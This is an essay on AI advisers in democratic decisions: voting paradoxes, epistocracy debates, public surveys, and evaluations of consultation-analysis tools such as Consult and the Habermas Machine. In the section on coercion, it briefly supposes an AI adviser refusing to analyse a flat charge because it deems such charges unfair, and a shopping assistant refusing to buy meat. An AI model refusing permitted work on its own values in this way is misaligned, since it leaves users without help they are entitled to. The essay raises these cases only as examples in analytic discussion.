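Without a correct answer to aim for, we might at least want a rule that turns people's rankings into a sensible ranking for the whole city. Majority voting does not always do this. Suppose three residents rank the options like this:

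| | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Flat charge | Discounted charge | No charge |
| Ben | Discounted charge | No charge | Flat charge |
| Cara | No charge | Flat charge | Discounted charge |

Ana wants as little traffic as possible. Ben would accept a charge only if low earners paid less. Cara opposes any charge, but thinks that if there is one, everybody should pay the same. The flat charge beats the discounted charge, the discounted charge beats no charge, and no charge beats the flat charge, each by two votes to one. Whichever option the council chooses, a majority would prefer another.

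The order of voting then decides the result. If the council first chooses between the two charges and then votes between the winner and no charge, the city gets no charge. If it first chooses between the discounted charge and no charge, it ends up with the flat charge. An AI adviser that helps set the agenda could therefore determine the outcome without changing anyone's mind.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule completely avoids such difficulties. His theorem applies whenever a finite group of at least two people ranks three or more options. It says that no rule can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

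- Unanimity: if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- Independence: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No dictator: no single person's preferences always prevail.

Pairwise majority voting meets all three conditions but can produce a cycle instead of a ranking, as it does with Ana, Ben and Cara. The Borda count always gives a ranking, apart from ties, but violates independence. It chose the discounted charge when 551 citizens liked the flat charge best and 450 liked the discounted charge best. If the council removed "no charge" from the list, the flat charge would win by 551 to 450, even though nobody had changed their opinion of either charge.

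Arrow's theorem does not show that every vote is arbitrary. Cycles cannot occur among an odd number of voters if they all see the options as running from weak to strong and prefer those closer to their own ideal. Cara breaks this pattern by ranking the compromise last. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings, which do not show that a shopper barely minds the charge while a cleaner could lose her job over it. A rule that considered this would have to compare how much the charge matters to different people, and that comparison would be open to dispute.

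The theorem also applies to experts' rankings. But if nine engineers vote on which measure shortens journeys the most and their votes form a cycle, at least some of them are mistaken, and the council can look for more evidence. Residents' preferences can form a cycle without anyone being mistaken, in which case more evidence about traffic may not help.

### A majority for every reason but not for the charge

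Problems also arise when people vote on several connected questions. Suppose everyone agrees that the city should introduce the charge if, and only if, it cuts delay and cutting delay justifies the cost. The 1,001 citizens divide into three groups:

| | Does it cut delay? | Does cutting delay justify the cost? | Introduce the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 334 citizens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 334 citizens | Yes | No | No |
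| 333 citizens | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (668) | Yes (667) | No (667) |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each citizen's are consistent, because the majority accepts both reasons for the charge but rejects the charge itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts. A majority of judges may agree that there was a valid contract, and a different majority that the defendant's actions would have broken it, while only a minority finds the defendant liable.

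List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. If a rule accepts any combination of consistent individual views, and treats all people alike and all questions alike, it cannot guarantee that the group will answer every question without contradicting itself.

A group can avoid contradictions by giving up one of these requirements. It can let a small body resolve them, as the city's councillors do, or it can require more than a simple majority. With these three questions, accepting an answer only if more than two thirds support it would prevent contradictions, but it would leave the city with no decision on the charge, since 667 is just under two thirds of 1,001. Discussion may also bring people's views close enough together to remove the contradiction, but this isn't guaranteed.

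The contradictions can also build up over time. List and Pettit imagine a party whose members vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to cut other spending. An AI adviser that summarised each public consultation separately could similarly report to a council that residents want lower charges, more buses and no cuts.

### Counting reasons or counting conclusions

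In practice, the council mainly has to choose between two procedures. It can ask people only about the charge and adopt the majority's answer (the conclusion-based procedure), or ask about each reason separately and work out what the majority's answers imply (the premise-based procedure). With the citizens in the table, it would reject the charge under the first procedure and introduce it under the second. Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deciding by public discussion does not determine which to use.

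An AI adviser that bases its recommendation on citizens' views also has to choose. It could truthfully report that two thirds of residents oppose the charge, or that two thirds think it would reduce delays and two thirds think shorter delays would be worth the cost. Councillors could easily reach different decisions depending on which summary they saw. Even a tool that labels both opinions and topics, as Consult does, would not give the council everything it needs for the premise-based procedure, because a resident who doesn't mention delays hasn't said whether the charge would reduce them.

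Such disagreements may be common. List calculates in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* that if every combination of individual views is equally likely, the two procedures disagree about 25% of the time when a large group considers two reasons. Under a similar assumption, majority preferences over three options form a cycle only about 9% of the time. Real disagreements are probably rarer than 25%, because people who like a policy also tend to believe it will work.

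Which procedure is more accurate depends on what people know. Suppose both reasons for the charge are correct, and each citizen has a 65% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the other. A citizen then has only a 42% chance of accepting both (0.65² = 0.4225). Among 1,001 independent citizens, it is almost certain that a majority will accept each reason but a majority will reject the charge. List compares the conclusion-based procedure in such cases to a medical test that nearly always comes back negative, whether or not the patient is ill.

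In other cases, people judge the conclusion better than the reasons. Suppose the charge will work only if the cameras, the payment system and the extra buses all work. If 60% of residents correctly sense that something will go wrong, but a third of them blame each part, then 80% of residents will approve of each part. The premise-based procedure would therefore approve a scheme that most people expected to fail. List gives the similar example of a space agency whose experts can tell that a shuttle is unsafe but disagree about which component is faulty.

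Asking about reasons can also undo an agreement. Suppose a third of residents support the charge only because it will clean the air, a third only because it will shorten journeys, and a third only because it will pay for buses. Everyone wants the charge, but two thirds reject each reason for it. The council may not need an agreed reason if it only has to decide what to do, but it probably does if it has to defend the charge in court or apply the same principle to parking fees next year.

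These comparisons of accuracy assume that every question has a correct answer. In the city's case, only the question of whether the charge would reduce delay clearly has one. There is a good argument for settling that question with the best available evidence, and then asking residents whether they would want a charge that cut delay by the expected amount. If the evidence showed that the charge would work, the 333 citizens who opposed it only because they expected it to fail would no longer object, and a majority of citizens, 667, would support it. But someone still had to divide the question into these two parts, and List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which claims should serve as reasons and which as conclusions. A resident who is certain that the charge is unfair may start from that belief and conclude that no reduction in delay could justify it.

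### Are there moral experts?

Even if there is a correct answer to how much hardship poorer drivers should bear, we may not be able to identify the people who know it. Prijić-Samaržija describes some critics of epistocracy who deny that moral experts exist, and others who think such experts might exist but would be too influenced by their own interests and backgrounds to judge well for everyone.

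Christiano is more cautious. He does not claim that everyone is equally good at moral reasoning, and he thinks a person may reasonably treat someone else as a moral adviser. But he argues that the public could not accept any test of moral competence as a basis for distributing power. People with different moral views would disagree about the right answers, and those who got less power would suspect that the test favoured the interests of those who got more.

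People who study ethics still have a role. A philosopher may notice that the council's reason for exempting taxis applies equally to care workers, or know of an objection to the discount that nobody in the city has considered. Councillors can assess such an argument for themselves, so they do not need to defer to her, whereas most of them have to rely largely on an engineer's word for the result of a traffic model.

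An AI adviser has reason to give the nine transport experts more weight than nine residents on journey times. When the question is how much hardship is acceptable, it can pass on any good argument the experts make, but it should count their votes the same as anyone else's.

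## Does accurate advice carry a right to be followed?

Suppose the AI adviser makes good use of the nine experts' forecasts and the residents' priorities, and correctly recommends a congestion charge with a discount for low earners. The councillors read the recommendation, discuss it and vote for no charge. They have made a mistake, but they have not exceeded their powers, because being correct about a policy does not entitle anyone to impose it.

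Estlund uses "authority" to mean the moral power to put people under a duty by commanding them. His example of the nutritionist showed that knowing better does not confer this power. In a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he argued that if whoever knew best were allowed to rule, we could determine whether Catholics had a right to govern everyone else just by finding out whether Catholicism was true.

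Caplan, the economist who compared voters' beliefs with those of economists, replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer to "What makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since a majority of the 1,001 citizens would also impose its will on the rest. Estlund agrees in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities boss people, but says some bosses are legitimate.

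Estlund does not think fairness alone makes democratic decisions binding. A coin toss would treat every resident equally, since none could influence the result, but few people would feel bound by it. We want votes partly because we expect people's views to be better than random. Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a convicted prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, but the verdict would not bind him if trials had no tendency to convict the guilty.

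Accuracy can therefore help give a procedure authority without giving any to the most accurate person in it. A DNA analyst may be far more reliable than the twelve jurors, but the jurors deliver the verdict. Good forecasts from an AI adviser likewise strengthen the council's claim to be obeyed without giving the adviser such a claim.

### Advice and commands

The philosopher Joseph Raz describes a legitimate command as one that replaces the reasons you would otherwise have acted on. Advice gives you another reason to weigh with the rest. If the adviser forecasts that the charge will cut delays by 12%, a councillor can weigh that against the cost to poorer drivers. If the council's rules made the adviser's recommendation binding, she would have to follow it even if she thought that cost outweighed the shorter delays.

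Raz also holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already had reason to do. An accurate AI adviser might meet this condition and still have no right to be obeyed. *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019) discusses Stephen Darwall's counterexample to Raz, a financial expert who knows how you should save for retirement. You would do better by obeying her, but she has no standing to demand that you do. Raz accepted that expertise is not enough and said that it must be combined with something else, such as a need for people to coordinate. For instance, drivers should obey a well-programmed traffic light partly because everyone else is relying on it too.

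Peter thinks Darwall goes too far in denying that expertise can support authority at all. When a flight attendant directs passengers out of a burning plane, it matters that he knows what he is doing and isn't just shouting instructions that happen to work. But she argues that most political questions are too complex for anyone to have such secure expertise, so decision-makers must be accountable to the people their decisions affect. This part of her argument could weaken if AI systems became reliable on many more policy questions.

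Although the adviser has no right to be followed, residents may have a right to councillors who consider its advice. If a council ignored a reliable warning that a new junction would be dangerous, the people injured there would have a serious complaint. The council would have failed in a duty to them, not to the software. A duty to consider advice is much weaker than a duty to obey it, because a councillor can consider the advice and still vote against it.

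### When advice becomes rule

These distinctions protect the councillors' authority only if the councillors can reject advice in practice. An official who has no time to check advice may approve it by default. Suppose checking a recommendation properly takes two hours, and the adviser sends her 40 a week. She could check fewer than half of them even if she did nothing else.

A rule that officials must justify any departure from the advice can have a similar effect. The rule is useful because it stops people from quietly ignoring inconvenient evidence. But suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it fails, part of the blame falls on the software. If she rejects it and it was right, she takes three times as much blame. Her expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she follows the advice and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she rejects it, so she will be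 tempted to follow advice that she believes is probably wrong. She will have a selfish reason to reject it only if she is more than 75% sure it is wrong. Asking for a written reason for either decision would remove some of this imbalance.

If the official can't see the reasons for a recommendation, she can do little except defer to it or reject it entirely. If she could see that the forecast assumed early-morning buses would run on time, and she knew that those buses often failed to arrive, she could ask for a new forecast.

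Civil servants interviewed for *Potential negative effects of artificial intelligence in Kazakhstan's public sector* described overload, dependence on digital systems, and difficulty working out who was responsible for what. They saw the systems as authoritative but only partly understood them. They were talking about digital systems in general, and interviews in one country cannot show how common these problems are elsewhere. Still, the problems they described, taken together, come close to the conditions under which advice becomes binding in practice.

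To test whether this has happened, the council could give one group of officials a file on an invented scheme with a recommendation to approve it, and give another group the same file with a recommendation to reject it. The gap between the two groups' approval rates estimates π, the probability in the opinion-leader model that someone follows the AI instead of her own judgment. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second approve the scheme, the estimate is 0.4. This is a better test than counting how often officials follow the advice, because they may simply agree with it.

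An adviser with that much influence over each person can have far more over a group. Suppose 40 councillors vote independently, each with a 70% chance of supporting whatever the adviser recommends. A majority will back the recommendation more than 99% of the time, even though every councillor is free to reject it and makes up her own mind most of the time. Party loyalties would change the figure in a real council, but occasional dissent by individuals does not show that the council is in charge.

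A reputation for accuracy can make advice harder to reject. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that people must be able to withdraw the authority they grant, and asks who would be qualified to resist a judgment that everyone considered superintelligent. Deference would then become "blind deference". This concern seems right for forecasts, but a councillor can reject the recommended traffic charge without knowing more about traffic than the adviser. She can accept every number in the recommendation and still think that the charge places too great a burden on night-shift workers.

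Courts have an advantage here because judges usually have to give reasons. If a judge explains how an AI's answer affected a ruling, the losing side can dispute it on appeal. According to Schneier and Sanders, a Colombian judge in 2023 was the first to say publicly that AI had helped with a ruling, and the US judge Kevin Newsom began using AI a year later for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes.

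### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, goes well beyond advice and defends letting AI make some policies itself. The argument has three premises:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to work out what those are.
2. It should implement the policies that are best by that standard.
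3. AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain scientific, engineering and economic areas.

Sætra did not think AI was good enough in 2020, but he assumed it would become so to see which objections remained. He imagines a magical decision box of unknown origin that takes goals and constraints from people and returns policies. It clearly outperforms human experts in rigorous tests, and nobody has found a major error, but nobody can work out how it reaches its answers.

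| Objection | Sætra's reply |
|---|---|
| People need full political participation to be satisfied | Most take little part now, and they would still debate society's basic values |
| People will not consider a government legitimate if they take no part in it | They would choose its goals and could help design its algorithms |
| Computers should not make decisions that affect people's wellbeing | This would also rule out self-driving cars and even brake assistance |
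| People cannot see how AI reasons | Politicians often can't follow their experts' reasoning either, and can judge policies by their results |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for an AI's decisions | Its makers, or a human council that supervises it, could take responsibility |

He concludes that these objections do not defeat an AI technocracy if people keep democratic control of its goals, monitor it for bias and other harm, and can step in if it fails.

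Judging by results works best when the results come quickly. One of Sætra's examples is an AI that adjusts traffic lights and speed limits to keep traffic moving and reduce casualties. A city could compare journey times within weeks. Feedback on a congestion charge is much slower and rarer. *Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert to make up for your own unreliability is justified only if a policy of obeying them doesn't bring very similar problems. The box passes this test because people have checked its record. A council that can't tell a good forecast from a bad one, and has no such record to consult, may be just as bad at choosing which AI to obey.

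Setting the goals in advance also leaves a lot undecided. Even with the traffic lights, someone has to decide how many extra injuries would be too many for a given saving in time. Other choices, such as whether the charge should be flat or discounted, appear only after the engineers have done their calculations. An AI that had to bring every such choice back to the citizens would be much closer to an adviser than to a ruler, but without that requirement it would be choosing some of the goals itself.

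Sætra's replies about participation are weaker than his reply about results. He says AI technocracy could make people more equal than any democracy, since they would be "equally deprived of participation in policy formation". But deciding policy by coin toss would make people equal in the same way. He also states the legitimacy objection as a prediction about what people will accept. Even if a survey proved that prediction false, Estlund could still ask what gave the AI, or the company that built it, the right to rule.

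Sætra acknowledges that putting AI in power partly means empowering its makers, who usually want profit. In a later interview on the podcast Pondering AI, *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he says government always includes some technocracy and some democracy, and advises against going "all out".

### A people's own achievements

Better AI would strengthen most of Sætra's case, but it would not answer the objection in Donahue's *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025). Donahue considers an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to it. For example, it would not shift power from poorer voters to better-educated ones, because both groups would lose power. Real models have leanings, but an AI whose leanings made it less accurate than people would not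 fit Donahue's definition. Estlund's requirement that a justification be acceptable from every qualified point of view seems harder to meet, since people could reasonably doubt that a particular AI was as good as its makers said.

Donahue's own objection is that every form of epistocracy gives a people as a whole, as opposed to its individual members, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose one country abolishes slavery after decades of campaigning and a vote, and another does so because an AI orders it. Their laws are equally just, but only the first country's people achieved abolition together.

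This is a real loss, but it can't always be decisive. If the AI would have ended slavery thirty years earlier, the people enslaved in those years would have had little reason to wait so that their fellow citizens could end it themselves. The objection is also weak in technical matters, since hardly anyone would regard the timing of traffic lights as a moral achievement.

Choosing to be ruled by a wise AI might itself be an achievement, but it would be only one, and later generations would have no part in it.

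A decision made with advice can still be a city's own achievement. If residents and councillors learn from the adviser that a flat charge would hurt night-shift workers, argue about it and agree to pay for a discount, the decision is still theirs. It is much less clearly theirs if the adviser proposed the discount and the councillors approved it without reading it, along with thirty other items.

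### Commands, coercion and having an alternative

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask who should choose the values that developers build into AI systems. One answer is to defer to philosophical theories or experts on ethics, and another is to let the people affected decide. Reasonable people disagree deeply about values, so nobody can simply show that a system has the right ones. Supporters of the democratic approach hope to make up for this by giving everyone affected a say.

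Steingrüber and Baum think the main danger is coercion, not authority. A self-driving car that refuses to go above a certain speed doesn't command its passenger to slow down, but it does restrict what she can do. If this is coercion, the people coercing her are those who chose the car's rules. To show that it favours the democratic approach, its supporters would have to establish four things:

- AI systems' built-in values can coerce their users.
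- Such coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic choice of values would justify it.
- Relying on experts could not prevent it.

Each of these is open to doubt. A shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce a user who can easily switch to another assistant or buy it herself. Some people may reasonably reject the rules of a democratic procedure before it starts. People who disagree deeply may agree on so little that the developers still have to choose most of the system's values.

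Experts might also appeal to a rule for acting when we are unsure which moral view is right. Under one such rule, we score each option according to each view, multiply each score by our confidence in that view, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose we are 60% confident in a view that scores the flat charge at 10 and the discounted charge at 7, and 40% confident in a view that scores them at −20 and 5. The flat charge gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and the discounted charge gets 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2. We would therefore choose the discounted charge, even though the view we find more likely scores the flat one higher. But somebody has to choose the 60% and decide that a score of 10 means the same on both views, and residents could reasonably object to either choice.

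Steingrüber and Baum conclude that deferring to experts and aggregating citizens' views may each be insufficient alone. They suggest combining the two, for instance by letting experts add reasons that the public has missed. They also want safeguards against AI monopolies, so that people can switch to a system with different values.

Being able to switch to another AI adviser protects officials much better than it protects residents. If an adviser refused to analyse a flat charge on the grounds that such charges are unfair, councillors could consult another system. A driver who objects to the charge itself cannot switch councils without moving house, so she has to rely on elections, appeals and public argument.

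### What each side has to show about advice

Anyone who wants officials to give an AI's advice special weight has to show that the advice is accurate on the kind of question officials face, which is usually about the effects of a decision and not just future events. They also have to show that officials would decide better by giving the advice more weight. Berger and colleagues found that people often ignored correct AI advice, which is some evidence for this, though it does not come from policy work. Even strong evidence would support only a duty to read the advice and take it seriously. An argument for a duty to obey it would also have to answer Estlund's objection.

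Critics have to show that the advice controls decisions in practice, for example by measuring π, rather than just repeat the objections to AI rule. They should also compare the AI with the advisers it would replace, since a minister may find it just as hard to check a civil servant's economic model. Sætra relies on this comparison, but he also quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who replies that an existing problem is no excuse for a more serious one.

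Critics of hidden reasoning also have to say whom it wrongs. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. If the city refuses a driver a low-income discount, the driver has a strong claim to know why. But when the adviser recommends a policy to the council, the councillors can give the public their own reasons, as long as those are the real reasons they voted for it.

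### What people say they would accept

Whether people would accept an AI's influence is a separate question from whether that influence would be legitimate. For example, people may welcome a ruler who has no right to rule, or resent a tax that a legitimate government has the right to collect.

*Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) surveyed 1,115 people aged 18 to 74 from an online panel representative of Germany. Respondents rated six uses of AI on a five-point scale: routine administrative tasks, complex administrative tasks, informing political decisions in places such as ministries, assisting members of parliament, making decisions in place of politicians, and standing for election. Support fell as the AI's authority rose. Only routine administration scored above the midpoint on average, so many Germans were sceptical even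 of AI that only advised. Support for the last two uses was very low, although about 10% of respondents gave scores of three or more.

IE University's 2021 survey, which König also discusses, found much more support for AI. Support for replacing members of parliament with AI ranged from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. However, IE University asked whether people wanted to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give their seats to an AI, so someone who mainly wanted fewer politicians might well have said yes. König's question is better evidence because it was about AI making political decisions and didn't also offer a smaller parliament.

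People seem to draw a similar line for human experts. König cites research by Eri Bertsou showing that people want experts to design and carry out policies more than to decide on them, although in older data, from 2008, most people in 19 of 27 EU countries had a positive view of experts making decisions. Yet in König's own survey, people who favoured rule by experts were no more likely than others to support AI in politics. He suggests they were thinking of human experts. Greater accuracy might not win people over either, since another German study, by Starke and Lünich, concluded that people may find AI unacceptable in EU decision-making even if it produces better results.

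People's ideas about democracy were related to their support for AI that would replace politicians, but not for AI that would assist them. Those who valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions were more opposed to replacing politicians. General optimism about AI outside politics was by far the best predictor of support for AI that assists politicians. König's respondents answered before most people had used a chatbot, so their views on AI advisers may have changed considerably since, in either direction.

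## How faithfully do AI tools report what citizens think?

König's respondents answered on a five-point scale, so researchers could count the answers without interpreting them. Residents reply to a consultation in their own words, which someone has to interpret. AI tools can sort these replies into themes or draft a statement that a group of residents might accept. They can also simulate respondents, who are questioned in place of real residents.

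Any of these tools can get people's views wrong. Even an accurate report can misrepresent the city if the people it covers aren't typical of it, and most published tests don't measure this second problem.

### Sorting consultation replies

Consult drafts a list of themes from consultation replies, and officials can edit the list before the tool labels each reply. Evaluators compare these labels with a human reviewer's, using a measure called the F1 score. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also chose, and recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. The score combines them:

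F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a resident writes that the congestion charge is too expensive, the buses are unreliable and the cameras are intrusive. The reviewer assigns all three themes, but the tool finds only cost and buses. Its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3, and its F1 score is 0.8. Evaluators average the F1 scores of all the replies, and a perfect match would give 1.

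Consult's first live test was on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 score of 0.76. Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of the answers.

The reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own and typically spent 23 seconds on each answer. Some of the agreement may therefore come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a suggestion.

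The remaining differences changed how some themes ranked, although Makinson and colleagues say the effect was negligible. In their example question, Consult found 318 mentions of its top theme and 277 of the next. After the reviewers corrected its output, the counts were 250 and 329, so the top two themes swapped places. In four of the six questions, one theme moved by four or five places.

Consult was also poor at detecting when a theme was missing from the list. It labelled answers "other" 47 times, while reviewers used that label 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. The reviewers later realised that Consult's original long list had covered most of the missing themes and that they should have trusted it more. If officials in the city merged "early buses fail to arrive" into "public transport", the tool could label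 every reply correctly and the council would still not learn about the early buses.

### Better than human reviewers?

On the review of the water industry, which received more than 50,000 responses, Consult's labels scored 0.79 against those of one group of reviewers and 0.82 against those of another. The two groups' labels scored 0.74 against each other, according to the UK government. Consult therefore agreed with each group at least as closely as the groups agreed with each other.

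According to the same announcement, Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool because a match with either group counted as agreement. If it had matched each group 60% of the time, and the matches were independent, it would have matched at least one group 84% of the time.

In the largest test, reported in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to a consultation on disability benefits. The AI tool, Consult, scored 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 when compared with each other. However, the two scores come from different stages of the test, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between those stages.

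Results from a campaign website show how much Consult's score can depend on the stage at which it is measured. In the earlier stage, two people reviewed each answer, and Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored against each other. In the later stage, with one reviewer per answer, its score rose to 0.86. Better themes may explain part of the rise, but if they do, the main comparison of 0.816 with 0.710 isn't like for like either.

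DSIT opened a waiting list for Consult in July 2026 and plans to introduce it across government in 2027. Human checks will probably become less thorough as its use grows. The UK government said in May 2025 that officials would soon stop reviewing every response to major consultations individually (*Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*).

### A blind test

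The Department for Transport's tool works similarly. The software runs the replies through language models several times, in different random orders, and merges the resulting themes. Officials read a random sample of replies and correct the list of themes. The software then combines several models' votes on whether each theme applies to each reply.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is especially useful because it includes a blind test, in which people and the tool analysed the same replies independently. In live consultations, people instead started from the tool's output and corrected it.

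| | People worked separately | People corrected the tool's output |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the human themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 score for labelling replies | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anchoring is an obvious explanation for the gap, but may not be the only one. The two tests used different questions, and the department improved the tool between some of them. Still, the blind results are better evidence of what the tool can do without help.

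Even the blind score of 0.75 covers only part of the process, because people had written the themes for that test. If a tool misses a theme when it drafts the list, it cannot attach that theme to any reply later. In a 2024 test by Francis and colleagues, which the Department for Transport cites, AI systems both wrote and applied the themes, and the best F1 score was only 0.45. Newer models may do much better, but the result explains why the department asks people to check the list of themes first.

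The models' confidence was near its maximum for every label tested, including those that people thought were wrong. The department had also hoped to use this confidence to decide which labels to check, but could not.

The tool's accuracy did not differ systematically between demographic groups, but the test covered only three questions and the respondents came from an online research panel. Only seven respondents had no formal qualifications, too few to analyse separately.

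### When sorting errors matter

Even a fairly high error rate may not change the council's overall picture. DSIT found that an early version of Consult, built on GPT-4o, now an old model, matched a senior adviser's judgement about 85% of the time on whether a reply was for or against a proposal. Suppose the city receives 560 replies against the charge and 441 in favour, and the tool mislabels 15% of each. It would report about 542 against and 459 in favour, which is still a majority against the charge, though a smaller one.

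Errors that all go in one direction are more dangerous. If the tool read every supportive reply correctly but mistook 15% of the critical ones for support, perhaps because they were sarcastic, it would report 476 against and 525 in favour. It would have made fewer mistakes than in the previous example, but they would have reversed the result. An F1 score doesn't show which kind of error a tool makes, so the council should also check whether the mistakes favour one side.

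### Who replies to a consultation

Even if a tool labels every reply correctly, the council could still get a wrong picture of what the city thinks, because people choose whether to answer a consultation (self-selection). Those who feel strongly, have spare time or belong to an organised group are more likely to answer. The F1 score compares two readings of the same replies, so it gives no information about people who didn't reply.

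The water review is an extreme case. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 (about 96%) came through four campaigns. The largest, run by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, produced 28,458. The total mostly shows whom the campaigns reached, although their supporters are entitled to be heard and many of them live with the pollution they complain about.

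Self-selection could easily reverse the result in the city. Suppose opponents of the charge are twice as likely to reply as supporters. To estimate support among all residents, we have to count each opposing reply half as much:

441 / (441 + 560/2) = 0.61.

A consultation with 56% of replies against the charge would then come from a city where 61% of people support it. If opponents were only about 27% more likely to reply than supporters, the city would be evenly split. The council can't work out the two sides' relative reply rates from the replies alone, however many it receives.

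The Department for Transport acknowledges that respondents are generally self-selecting and that its counts don't show how common a view is among the public. Its guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" instead of exact percentages. The tool also gives an uncertainty range for each theme, calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the replies. That range shows how much the count might vary among similar respondents, but a reader could easily mistake it for a margin of error for the whole public.

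Correcting for age, income and neighbourhood would help, but it would miss differences in people's motives, as correcting votes for demographics does. If the council wants to know how many residents support the charge, it should ask a random sample and work hard to get answers from the people it selects.

An open consultation is better for discovering reasons and local facts, including ones that very few people mention, such as the unreliable early buses. The transport department's tool searches for these rare points separately and labels them "golden insights". In live consultations, it found 90% of the insights on the officials' final list, although the officials had started that list from the tool's suggestions.

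### The Habermas Machine

Consult leaves disagreements as it finds them. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to write a statement that people who disagree can all accept. In the experiments, groups of up to five people worked through these steps:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
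2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, using what that person wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those.
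7. They choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The simulated election uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. If the results form a cycle, the method relies on the larger majorities, so it can still choose a draft. However, no rule for combining rankings avoids every difficulty.

Suppose five residents discuss the congestion charge, and the system has three drafts. One supports a flat charge, one opposes any charge, and one supports a discounted charge once the early buses are reliable. The system predicts these rankings:

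| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Flat charge | Discount and buses | No charge |
| 1 | Discount and buses | Flat charge | No charge |
| 2 | No charge | Discount and buses | Flat charge |

The compromise beats each of the other drafts by three votes to two, even though only one person likes it best. But if the system predicted that person's ranking wrongly, and they actually prefer the flat charge to the compromise, the flat charge should have won by three votes to two. One wrong prediction can decide what a small group sees. The participants' own rankings provide a check, but only among the drafts the system shows them.

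Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 participants. People preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the system's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

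The figure would have been 50% if people had no preference, so the system's advantage in quality is modest. Its advantage in speed is much larger, since it took seconds and the mediators took several minutes. The mediators were people playing that role for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat an experienced professional in a real dispute.

The final statements also gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, mainly after participants had written their criticisms. This may help a group reach agreement, but it makes the statements a poor report of opinion, because a councillor who reads the final statement cannot tell whether one person or four wanted the discount.

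### Is endorsement the same as deliberation?

Sætra, who defended the magical decision box, is much more critical of this system. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that people who write to a machine in isolation are not deliberating, because deliberation involves dealing with other people directly. Friction between people, he says, can help them understand the values behind a disagreement. He points out that the experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He also worries that people will examine a statement less critically if they assume the machine is neutral.

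The objection is strong if the council wants residents to understand each other better. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but that is different from coming to respect the people who hold them. The objection matters less if the council only wants a draft that residents can correct, because people who endorse a statement have at least had a chance to reject a false account of what they think.

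Endorsement can still be a weak test, because people readily accept vague statements. Nearly everyone in the city could endorse "transport should be fair and efficient", but the council would learn nothing from that about their views on the charge. This problem probably grows with the size of the group. A statement for all 1,001 citizens would have to satisfy far more people than a statement for one of the groups of five in the experiments, and checking it against a thousand opinions would be very hard.

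In one proposed solution, small groups first agree on statements, and the system then looks for agreement between groups. Residents could inspect the result at each stage. But each new summary could also lose details, and a complaint about early buses might be dropped over three rounds of compromise. The council should therefore keep the original opinions alongside the final statement.

### Polis and agreement between groups

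Polis, an online discussion platform, looks for agreement without writing anything on people's behalf. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support across them.

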